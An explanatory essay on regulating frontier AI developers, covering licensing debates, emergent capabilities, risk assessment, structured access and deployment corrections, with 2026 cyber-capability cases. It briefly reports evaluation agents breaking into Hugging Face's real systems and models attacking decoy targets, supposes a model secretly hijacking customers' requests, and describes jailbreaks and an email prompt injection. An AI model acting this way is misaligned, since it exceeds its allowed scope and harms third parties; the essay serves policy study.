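# Unexpected Capabilities and Proliferation as Reasons to Regulate Frontier AI Developers

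## Why regulate the developers of AI models and not only their uses?

Frontier AI regulation means rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models, regardless of what their customers later do with them. Many of the AI laws and proposals that existed by 2023 instead regulated how people could use AI in high-stakes settings, such as policing or power supply. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that rules of this kind would miss some of the gravest risks, because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, released models are hard to make safe, and models spread quickly to other people.

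### Which models, and whose rules

The argument concerns foundation models, AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A language model, for instance, first learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, and can then translate, summarise and write code. The developer is the company or group that trains the model and decides how to release it. A downstream user is anyone who then uses the model or builds a product on it.

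Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception.

The word "could" is deliberate. Many of the duties the authors propose, especially testing, apply before anyone knows what a model can do. A law that covered only models already proven dangerous would come too late to require the tests that provide the proof. In 2023 the authors did not think any released model had met their definition, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might, and suggested a very large amount of training compute (the calculation used to train a model) as a rough first marker. They admitted that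 their definition was too loose for a statute. Some of them would have preferred to define the frontier as any project that aims at new and broad capabilities, because a regulator could then decide who was covered without first judging how dangerous an unbuilt model might be.

Narrow models fall outside the definition of frontier AI even when they are clearly dangerous. Researchers once set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. But anyone who builds a system to maximise toxicity intends or at least foresees the harm, so a targeted law can deal with them. The case for a new regime rests on developers being surprised by what their models can do, which is unlikely here. A foundation model that someone could adapt into a narrow weapon-making tool still falls within the definition.

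*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors. Four gave OpenAI as an affiliation, two worked at Google DeepMind and one at Microsoft, so companies that the proposed rules would bind helped draft them. Most of the others came from universities and policy institutes. According to a note on the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim and does not commit any author's employer. In a summary of the same name, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager told readers that it was healthy to suspect a bias towards the companies. Anderljung, head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that some co-authors were less sure of the proposed regime than he was.

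### From surprise to regulation upstream

A rule for power stations works because the regulator knows where the power stations are, who runs them and roughly what can go wrong. Anderljung and colleagues think such rules are valuable, but they claim that with a general-purpose model, regulators no longer have the knowledge these rules depend on.

The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that nobody can list in advance everything a foundation model will be able to do. Its overall performance tends to improve smoothly with scale, but particular skills have sometimes appeared abruptly, and users keep discovering new ones after release. A rule written for known users in known settings does not cover a stranger who discovers that a general assistant can help with a weapon.

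The deployment safety problem is that safeguards are hard to make reliable. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Developers often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because that depends on what the user plans to do with the answer. Unexpected capabilities make this harder, since the safeguards then have to cover dangers the developer does not know about.

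Proliferation is the spread of a model, or of equivalent capabilities, beyond the developer's control. Using a trained model costs far less than training one, so many more people can misuse a frontier model than could build one. A model may spread through open release or theft, and rivals often reproduce its capabilities within a year or two. Some of those who obtain the capabilities will be criminals or hostile governments, whom no domestic regulator can reach.

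Anderljung combined the three in a hypothetical case in the 80,000 Hours interview. A developer trains a model, adds safeguards and releases it widely. Months later, somebody discovers that the model has a capability that should not be widely available. By then the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are on other people's computers, and nobody can recall them. A rule about use would not have helped much, because nobody knew there was anything to prohibit until the discovery, and the people most likely to do harm after it were the least likely to obey. The paper therefore concludes that regulation has to apply during development, at release and after release, when new tools or further training can make a model more capable than it was when the developer tested it.

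Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, rejected this step in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay that began as an invited critical review of the paper. He argued that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and that it harms no one until somebody connects it to something and uses it. Developing a model therefore cannot be a harmful act, in his view, and the law should regulate its use, as it does with computers or pen and paper. He is right about where the harm happens, but the dispute is over where a government can still prevent it. If thieves can take a model before its release, the last place to prevent harm may be the developer's own premises. Howard's better point is that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose device, so rules demanding a guarantee would amount to a ban on open release.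 The paper does say that it may be prudent not to release frontier models openly until safe release is demonstrably feasible.

### Standards, visibility and licences

Anderljung and colleagues outline a regime that starts with safety standards, which industry, academics, civil society and government would write together and keep revising. At a minimum, a developer would assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, set the conditions of release according to the risks found, and reassess those risks when new information arrives.

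Regulators also need to know what AI developers are doing. Companies could disclose information voluntarily at first and later under a legal duty, with audits to check their reports and legal protection for whistleblowers. A regulator's files on frontier models would be worth stealing, so the authors want governments to collect only what they need and share it with few people.

They begin with voluntary certification as a way to enforce standards, but expect it to be insufficient. A supervisory authority could go further and name offenders publicly, fine them, or, in bad cases, bar them from the market. These penalties all follow a breach, whereas a licence requires the developer to show compliance first.

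The authors consider requiring licences at two stages. A licence for release resembles drug approval, where a company may sell a medicine only after proper testing. A licence for development has fewer precedents, but experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone flies them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, submit to inspection and pass security checks. The authors want the earlier licence because a model can do damage before its official release. Thieves may steal it, staff and paid testers use it while it is nominally still in development, and a company may decide to keep it in-house permanently. A development licence might therefore require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins.

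They would limit licensing to the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate. They thought that requiring it for the systems of 2023 could be excessive.

The comparison with medicines is weaker than it looks. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examined whether approval like that of the US Food and Drug Administration would suit frontier AI and found several places where it fits badly. A drug is a definite product, but with an AI model it is hard to say exactly what the regulated product is. There is also deep uncertainty that nobody can put probabilities on. This uncertainty complicates the argument for licensing, because the unexpected capabilities that justify a licence also make it hard to say what an applicant should have to prove. The comparison with pathogens holds up better, because those rules govern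 who may hold a dangerous pathogen and how securely, and an inspector can check the security without predicting what the pathogen will do.

### Objections to licensing

Howard's main objection is that the proposed rules would concentrate power. The public would reach the best models only through restricted services, Howard argued, while a few companies kept the full versions. If AI becomes as powerful as Anderljung and colleagues fear, Howard warned, those companies could become more powerful than governments, and everyone else would have a strong motive to steal the models or take over the institutions that control them. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the danger of centralisation and propose action against abuses of market dominance and public support for wide access to low-risk systems. These measures address concerns about prices and competition, but not Howard's objection to a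 few companies holding the high-risk systems.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that licensing could be enforced, because training costs were falling. Between 2012 and 2019 the price of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, and they estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable openly available language models of 2023, would cost less than a million dollars to train. They argued that malicious developers would not apply for a licence, and that catching them would take increasingly intrusive surveillance of data centres. They thought licensing would delay these developers by a few years at best. It would also make thousands of products depend on a handful of models, so one security flaw could affect them all.

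Those two complaints conflict, since a rule too weak to stop anyone cannot also leave the field to a few firms. Both can be true only if the rule keeps out law-abiding newcomers but not criminals, which is possible but depends on how cheaply a criminal can build a frontier model. The paper acknowledges this weakness, saying that if millions of people could one day make such models, governments should put more effort into regulating use and into defence. A delay of a few years is still useful if defenders use the time.

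Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the agency that oversees it, was an obvious worry in 2023. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts how Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for a new agency to license the most capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the lobbying for licences could itself be seen as capture. The paper proposes familiar remedies: independent experts, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and a waiting period before a former regulator may work for a regulated company. These are sensible, but they depend on a government that can hire people who understand the technology as well as the companies do. Licensing also had support from outside the industry. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, and the youth group Encode Justice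 backed a tiered federal scheme.

The paper mostly raises questions about the abuse of power by governments, such as where to place the authority and what checks to put on it. Events have since made those questions pressing. After an executive order of June 2026, the US administration drew up a framework for reviewing new models before release. The framework is nominally voluntary, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported doubts in July about whether it would be voluntary in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system, and noted in October that the government had still not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases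 on unspecified criteria. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, wrote that officials were also dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had mostly not been shown them in advance.

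This differs from the regime the paper described, in which many parties wrote public standards. But it shows that a government can adopt licensing powers without the safeguards, and that the fears about state power and about incumbents can both come true at once.

Another objection is that regulation would reduce innovation. The paper concedes that any compliance cost slows development, other things being equal. It tentatively replies that the rules would apply to only a few rich companies, and that fixing a danger in the model saves thousands of smaller firms from having to deal with it in their products.

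Critics who feared human extinction had the opposite complaint, that the paper asked for far too little. They argued that fines and public shaming come only after a breach, and that even one breach might be too many if the model is dangerous enough. They wanted government oversight of training runs and clear rules for when to halt one. Anderljung, the paper's lead author, largely agreed, replying that the world would need stronger versions of the proposals, including approval before release and ideally before the training of especially risky models. He saw the paper as a way for a broad coalition to make the case for regulation in public, and a text with so many signatories tends to be weaker than some of them would like. That explains the hedging about licences and makes the paper poor evidence of what Anderljung himself thought sufficient. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate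 AI before development* openly takes the stronger position that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build and demand safety guarantees before development starts.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Even if the rules should apply to developers, regulators still have to decide which developers to cover. The paper leans towards deciding this by the properties of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes looking at the company instead.

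They are skeptical of rules about use. A bill that Texas considered in 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system with a material effect on decisions such as hiring. On their reading, an employer who used a chatbot to draft a job description might have had to write both. This is relevant to the innovation objection because it suggests that regulating uses, supposedly the lighter option, can burden far more people than regulating a few developers.

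They argue that rules triggered by a model's properties also fail because those properties keep changing. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed, that covered models trained with more than a set amount of compute. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves when it has more time to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities themselves would be worse, since it would give developers a reason not to test for them. Some risks also come from the company rather than from any model, since it may let a spy steal a valuable training method or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff.

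In their example, the law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year or plans to in the current one. A covered company might have to report regularly on any major new capability it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, so nobody would need to settle what counts as a new model. They think AI services are more like banking products than drugs. Regulators license drugs one by one because a drug does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky.

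Regulating companies by their spending is closer to the 2023 paper's approach than the contrast suggests. Anderljung and colleagues note in passing that a government could license either the activity or the entity, and several of their standards, such as internal audit and security against theft, already apply to the company. A spending trigger also fits their reasoning better than their own definition does, because if dangerous capabilities appear without warning, it is safer to watch every company that might produce them than to guess which models will have them.

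Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to regulating developers according to how much they spend. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected firms as one, and that the split would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. The second objection, which troubles them more, is that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss many of the people it needs to reach. They would still want the largest developers supervised, and they favour heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, but they say they have no very good answer to the rest of the problem.

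## Can a developer find dangerous capabilities before release?

Whether the law covers models or companies, developers are expected to find out what a model can do before they release it. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that any developer can do this completely. A language model's average error at predicting the next word fragment, known as the loss, is fairly easy to forecast because it falls smoothly as developers add computation and data and make the model larger. But the loss doesn't reliably predict how well a model will perform a particular task. Language models have improved quite suddenly at tasks as different as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. At a few tasks, performance got worse for a while as models grew larger.

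Developers cannot test for everything, because the tasks that a general model might do well are practically endless. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. More worryingly, Anderljung and colleagues add that a model may behave differently in use than in tests, so that a dangerous behaviour first appears after release.

### Are the sudden jumps real?

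In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that most of these apparent jumps came from the choice of measure. A test that gives credit only for exact answers can show a leap where a test that gives partial credit shows steady improvement. Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that others think the concept is poorly defined.

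Suppose an answer needs ten correct steps, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will reach the correct answer about 11% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). At 90% per step, it will do so about 35% of the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. The model's improvement therefore looks much larger to someone who marks only final answers than to someone who marks every step.

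Anderljung and colleagues answer the mirage argument in an appendix. They point out that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one people care about, such as how often a self-driving car crashes. A smoother measure might still give early warning, but the developer has to choose it in advance, and different choices lead to different forecasts. For example, if a model multiplies where it should have divided, its answer scores well on a count of mistakes but may be far from the correct number.

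This reply is good enough for a regulator. If the success rate of cyberattacks jumps, it hardly matters whether the underlying skill grew smoothly. Still, the mirage argument offers some practical hope, because a developer can track progress on each step of a dangerous task, provided someone has thought of the task and the developer knows its steps.

Research since then has not made forecasting dependable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Jones and colleagues had more success with a narrower problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A developer may test a model on thousands of requests, while the public will send it billions, so a very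 rare failure can escape the tests and still happen every day after release. They used the riskiest requests in a small sample to estimate how bad the worst would be in a sample up to three orders of magnitude larger. This method, too, requires someone to specify in advance which behaviour to look for.

### Abilities that users add later

A model can also gain abilities after testing ends. Anderljung and colleagues list five techniques for such post-deployment enhancement. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of one task, such as spotting propaganda. Chain-of-thought prompting tells the model to work through a problem step by step, and in the early 2020s adding this instruction could noticeably improve the answer. Users can connect a model to tools such as a calculator or a search engine, and even simple tools raised performance a good deal. They can also have a language model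 write and test many prompts until one works better. Finally, programmers can build the model into a larger program, using frameworks such as LangChain.

Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The other four techniques let the system as a whole do more without changing them. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tools into their products, so tests before release can cover these, but not techniques that nobody has invented yet. This is one reason the paper recommends that developers repeat their assessments after release.

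### Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked for techniques that AI developers could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which have spent decades trying to foresee disasters. Starting from an international standard, they found more than 100. They dropped those that deal only with risks to the business or don't account for unlikely catastrophes. They also dropped techniques for keeping staff reliable at routine tasks and for checking hardware, because staff errors and hardware faults seemed unlikely to cause an AI catastrophe at the time. From the rest they chose ten, favouring forward-looking techniques that can handle complicated interactions and combine the views of different experts.

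Three of these identify risks. Scenario analysis starts with trends, such as the spread of open models, and explores the dangers they might bring. The fishbone method starts with an accident and traces its causes by asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. Typologies and taxonomies sort known risks into categories, which makes gaps easier to see.

Five techniques analyse the causes, consequences and likelihood of a risk. Causal mapping draws the links between events, including feedback loops. In the Delphi technique, experts make forecasts separately, read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how likely each event would become if each of the others happened. Bow tie analysis and system-theoretic process analysis both examine safeguards. System-theoretic process analysis takes far more work, but can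 find accidents caused by interactions between parts when no single part has failed.

The remaining two, checklists and risk matrices, help a company judge whether a risk is acceptable. A checklist suits decisions that staff make often, and a matrix ranks risks by severity and likelihood.

Koessler and Schuett suggest using the Delphi technique to forecast, before training, which dangerous capabilities a model will have. They found only one study of the technique's long-range accuracy, in which a panel forecasting the future of the American mental health profession over 30 years was right about 14 of 18 scenarios. Forecasting a capability that no model has ever had is probably harder.

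### A bow tie for a hospital

Suppose a developer using bow tie analysis fears that a customer will add a tool that lets the developer's model attack hospital software. The team writes "the model breaks into a hospital's records system" in the middle of a page and the possible causes on the left. A customer might connect the model to a program that scans networks for weaknesses, or a criminal might take over an honest customer's account. Between each cause and the event, the team writes the controls that should prevent the event, such as identity checks on customers, limits on what a tool can reach, and stronger login security.

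The consequences go on the right: doctors lose access to records, the hospital cancels operations, and patients' data leaks. The team also adds controls there to limit the damage, such as an alert for unusual activity, suspension of the account, a call to the hospital, and the hospital's offline backups. A fuller version also lists what could defeat each control. For example, an attacker might split the job into small requests that each look harmless, so the alert would have to cover whole conversations.

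The exercise is useful even if nobody learns a new fact, because the team may notice that it cannot see what a customer's tool connects to, or that the hospital owns the most valuable safeguard, the backups.

But a bow tie diagram includes only the causes that someone has identified. Suppose a clinic uses the same model as an ordinary assistant for handling email, and an outsider sends an email with hidden instructions to search for passwords. The clinic is honest and has added no hacking tool, so the checks on customers and tools would not detect the problem. The safeguards on the right-hand side of the diagram depend less on predicting the cause, because offline backups help whatever caused the attack. A developer worried about uses it cannot foresee should therefore put more of its effort into those safeguards.

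Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that the method assumes simple chains of cause and effect and tends to record what people already know. They also say that all ten techniques together are insufficient for catastrophic risks from AI, and that developers also need to test directly for dangerous capabilities. They argue only that companies should not skip techniques that other industries already use.

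In a 2023 survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, which Koessler and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before releasing a model, and 94% that they should do so before training one. The survey measured support for these assessments and is little evidence of whether they work. Assessing risks before training is harder because there is no model to test, so the developer has to rely on forecasts.

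### From results to release

An assessment matters only if it can change the decision to release a model. Anderljung and colleagues outline four levels of risk, each with its own response.

| What the assessment finds | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even allowing for later enhancements | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | Releases it without further restrictions of this kind |
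| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person, but has no new insights | Keeps the weights from high-risk parties and monitors the model, perhaps for 12 months |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines and, without safeguards, could predict which pathogens would evade them | Releases it with safeguards, such as identity checks, limits on fine-tuning and bans on some uses |
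| Severe risks that safeguards cannot contain with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself | Withholds it, protects it from theft and considers deleting it |

Unforeseen uses matter most when the developer has found no dangerous capabilities but remains uncertain. A year of monitoring is a reasonable precaution if the developer can still withdraw the model. If it published the weights on the first day, nobody could act on any dangers that monitoring revealed. The boundary between restricted release and no release is vaguer because it depends on "sufficiently high confidence" in the safeguards, which the paper does not quantify.

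### The objection from context

Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already doubted that licensing would work, disputed the premise of such tests in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that a model's safety depends largely on where and how people use it. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model has no information that distinguishes them. The harmful part of a fraudulent email is usually the link or the attachment, which may never pass through the model. They concluded that most defences should sit outside the model, for example in email filters.

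Anderljung and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2023. They wrote that risk often depends on context, and that a capability is dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model. An assessment should also consider society's defences. For the hospital, this means asking both whether the model can break in and how well the staff maintain their software.

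So an assessment can include context, but only the context that the developer knows about. Nobody can list every setting in which people will use a model, or everything it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that passing a test does not prove a model is safe. But they still wanted experts to probe models for early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do, and the 2023 paper proposes testing largely for that purpose.

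### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to hack, and that its hacking abilities had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The company found these abilities in its own tests and held the model back from general release. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also beat a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before. Tests of the earlier version alone would therefore have underestimated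 what the later one could do.

There is a fuller record of how OpenAI found a danger in its unreleased model Astra. The company rates its models' hacking ability against thresholds it first published in 2023, and it had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol "High". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that after a few days of internal tests it could no longer rule out the top rating, "Critical", for Astra. A model can earn that rating by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

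OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had confirmed the rating by 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. The testers worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The new test was meant to measure how well Astra could exploit known flaws, but while taking it, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

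OpenAI delayed parts of the release and planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. This is release with safeguards in the 2023 paper's scheme. In tests that tried to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. There are further layers of monitoring, but someone still had to decide that it was tolerable for Astra not to refuse the other 8.5%, and the paper gives little guidance on how to decide that.

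In December the AI Security Institute reported on a harder range, Zero Energy. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network with no deliberately planted way in, and says experts had reviewed the security design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer", Shanklin reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

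GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differed only modestly on smaller tasks, although the jump from no successes to success on every attempt at the whole range looks like an emergent ability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on single network-attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. At 85% per step, an attack of twenty steps would succeed only about 4% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because the tasks were not the steps of Zero Energy, but it suggests that scores on single tasks would have given more warning than repeated failures on the whole range.

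Zero Energy measured what the models could do, not the risk to a real company. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders matters because Irregular found GPT-6 Astra barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, at 52% versus 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's experts had watched Astra break out of a hardened browser. Evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", but a failure in one set of tests is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

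Zero Energy's designers failed to predict how soon a model would beat it. OpenAI's testing still found the danger before release, partly because the company had been looking for this particular danger since 2023.

Testing did miss something in an earlier incident, when agents running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The surprise was that they attacked a real company outside the exercise. Their hacking skill can't have surprised anyone, since the evaluation existed to measure it. OpenAI afterwards built a test with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Anderljung and colleagues had asked for assessments of how controllable a model is as well as of what it can do, and this incident is a good reason to do both. The break-in also happened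 during an evaluation, so a rule about customers' uses would not have applied.

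## Can a developer limit harm after release?

The deployment safety problem that Anderljung and colleagues describe arises partly because refusal training does not remove a model's harmful abilities. It makes the model less likely to give dangerous answers, but a user who gets around the refusal can still use those abilities. Users can do this by disguising their request or by making their own text look like instructions from the developer.

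Developers can broaden their safeguards, but nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check conversations for signs of a cyberattack and block the model's response if they find any. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who tricks a classifier is more likely to get something from this "safety margin" than anything dangerous. The company still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such tricks. It worries most about a universal trick, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June.

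A classifier's safety margin helps with requests that resemble a known danger, but not in fields where nobody has built a classifier because nobody suspected a problem. In those fields, a developer needs some control that still works after an unexpected danger is discovered, such as the power to change who can use the model and what it will do for them.

### Lending the tool and keeping the information

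In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes a trained model as both a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that can write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Some biological laboratories already do something similar when they print DNA to order. They screen each request and send the customer the DNA, but not the machine that printed it.

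Withholding part of the software does not limit harm in the same way. Researchers at Microsoft built a chatbot called DialoGPT, whose answers were often offensive, so they published the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Users could generate nothing without that code, but those who found a substitute online had the complete system, including its offensive answers. Shevlane's explanation is that practical know-how has no halfway point where a user knows enough to do good but too little to do harm. A developer also cannot take back published information or stop recipients from passing it on.

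Structured access therefore relies on two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, and a developer can build them into the software or the procedure for getting access. To prevent the use of a language model for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want the model for that purpose. Controls on modification and reproduction protect the use controls, because a user who can retrain or rebuild a model can produce a version without its refusals.

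Safeguards are hard to enforce when a model runs on somebody else's computer. Researchers have designed models that stop working properly if anyone alters the weights, and others that need a secret key, but the developer still cannot see what the user is doing. Some products have to run locally anyway, such as self-driving cars, which can't rely on always having a good internet connection.

In a cloud service, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests. The developer can watch for abuse, cap the number of requests, close accounts and tighten the rules later. Users can't alter the model themselves, but the developer can let approved customers fine-tune it under supervision, or run an outside researcher's analysis and send back the results. The ability to tighten the rules later matters most for unforeseen uses, because the developer doesn't have to predict them before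 release.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. If the safeguards flag a question to Fable, an older model usually answers it instead. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Opus 4.8 as the usual substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

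This is structured access much as Shevlane described it. It partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model cannot distinguish an honest request from a criminal one, because checking the customer supplies some of the missing context. The safeguards also seem to reduce performance only slightly in at least some ordinary work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. But the average can hide a much larger loss for security engineers and biologists, whose questions often go to the weaker model.

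The arrangement also reduces users' privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Shevlane had listed monitoring that respects privacy among the unsolved problems, and Anthropic is preparing a system for large customers that would run the checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

### Who decides who gets access?

A developer that keeps the only copy of a model also decides who may use it. Shevlane considers the objection that this gives too much power to companies that want to sell AI services and may be accountable to no one for their choices. Howard raised much the same concern about licensing.

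Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies, rather than the developer, could set the rules of access, just as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children. He also doubts that open release spreads power. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say in how others use it or in what the common rules should be. Open release may make common rules impossible, because nobody could enforce them. People who already have power may also benefit most from a freely available technology. For example, even if anyone can buy handcuffs, the police still make the arrests, and even if anyone can get surveillance software, employees cannot use it on their bosses.

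He is right that downloading a model doesn't give people a say in how AI is governed, but neither does an account with a cloud service, so his reply works only if somebody builds the public oversight he has in mind. The reply also undervalues the freedom of holding a copy, which spares users the worry that the developer, or the developer's government, will one day cut them off.

### Corrections and who makes them

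*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) explains how a developer could use its control over access when a released model turns out to be dangerous. It distinguishes five kinds of deployment correction, meaning a restriction on such a model.

| Kind of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restricting users | Blocking an abuser, or keeping access only for an approved list |
| Limiting frequency | Capping prompts per hour, or the number of applications built on the model |
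| Restricting capabilities or features | Filtering outputs, ending fine-tuning, or shortening the text the model can take into account |
| Restricting uses | Banning high-stakes applications, or cutting off tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market, switching off its computers, or deleting it |

The four stages come from the way cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. During preparation, the company works out what might go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, decides who has the authority to act, and agrees on backups with customers who could not cope without the model. During monitoring, it collects evidence from the service, users and the news, and separates real incidents from false alarms. During execution, it first contains the harm, perhaps by closing an account, and then deals with the cause, which may require changing the model. Recovery includes finding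 out why earlier assessments missed the problem and testing the repaired model before restoring service.

Most of this planning starts from known threats, but O'Brien and colleagues also want staff to train for risks that nobody has identified, using general measures of severity and temporary restrictions that allow time for an investigation. In one of their scenarios, an automatic rule suspends most access once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The rule detects a model that is secretly hijacking other customers' requests, a failure nobody had predicted. But only about one in ten faulty answers reaches a person who can complain, so the rule would suspend access only when roughly 30% of answers were faulty.

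### When a higher usage limit leads to misuse

In another scenario, Company A has safely sold access to its model for a long time. At its customers' request, it raises the number of prompts they may send per hour. Some of them have been experimenting with agents, programs that call the model repeatedly to pursue a goal on their own. Under the old limit, these agents ran out of prompts several minutes into each hour. The new limit makes them practical, and startups sell them to the public. Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using agents to destabilise the government of a small country. It also emerges that a worldwide network of agents is gathering trade secrets about American computer chips through hacking and deceptive emails, and nobody knows who is behind it.

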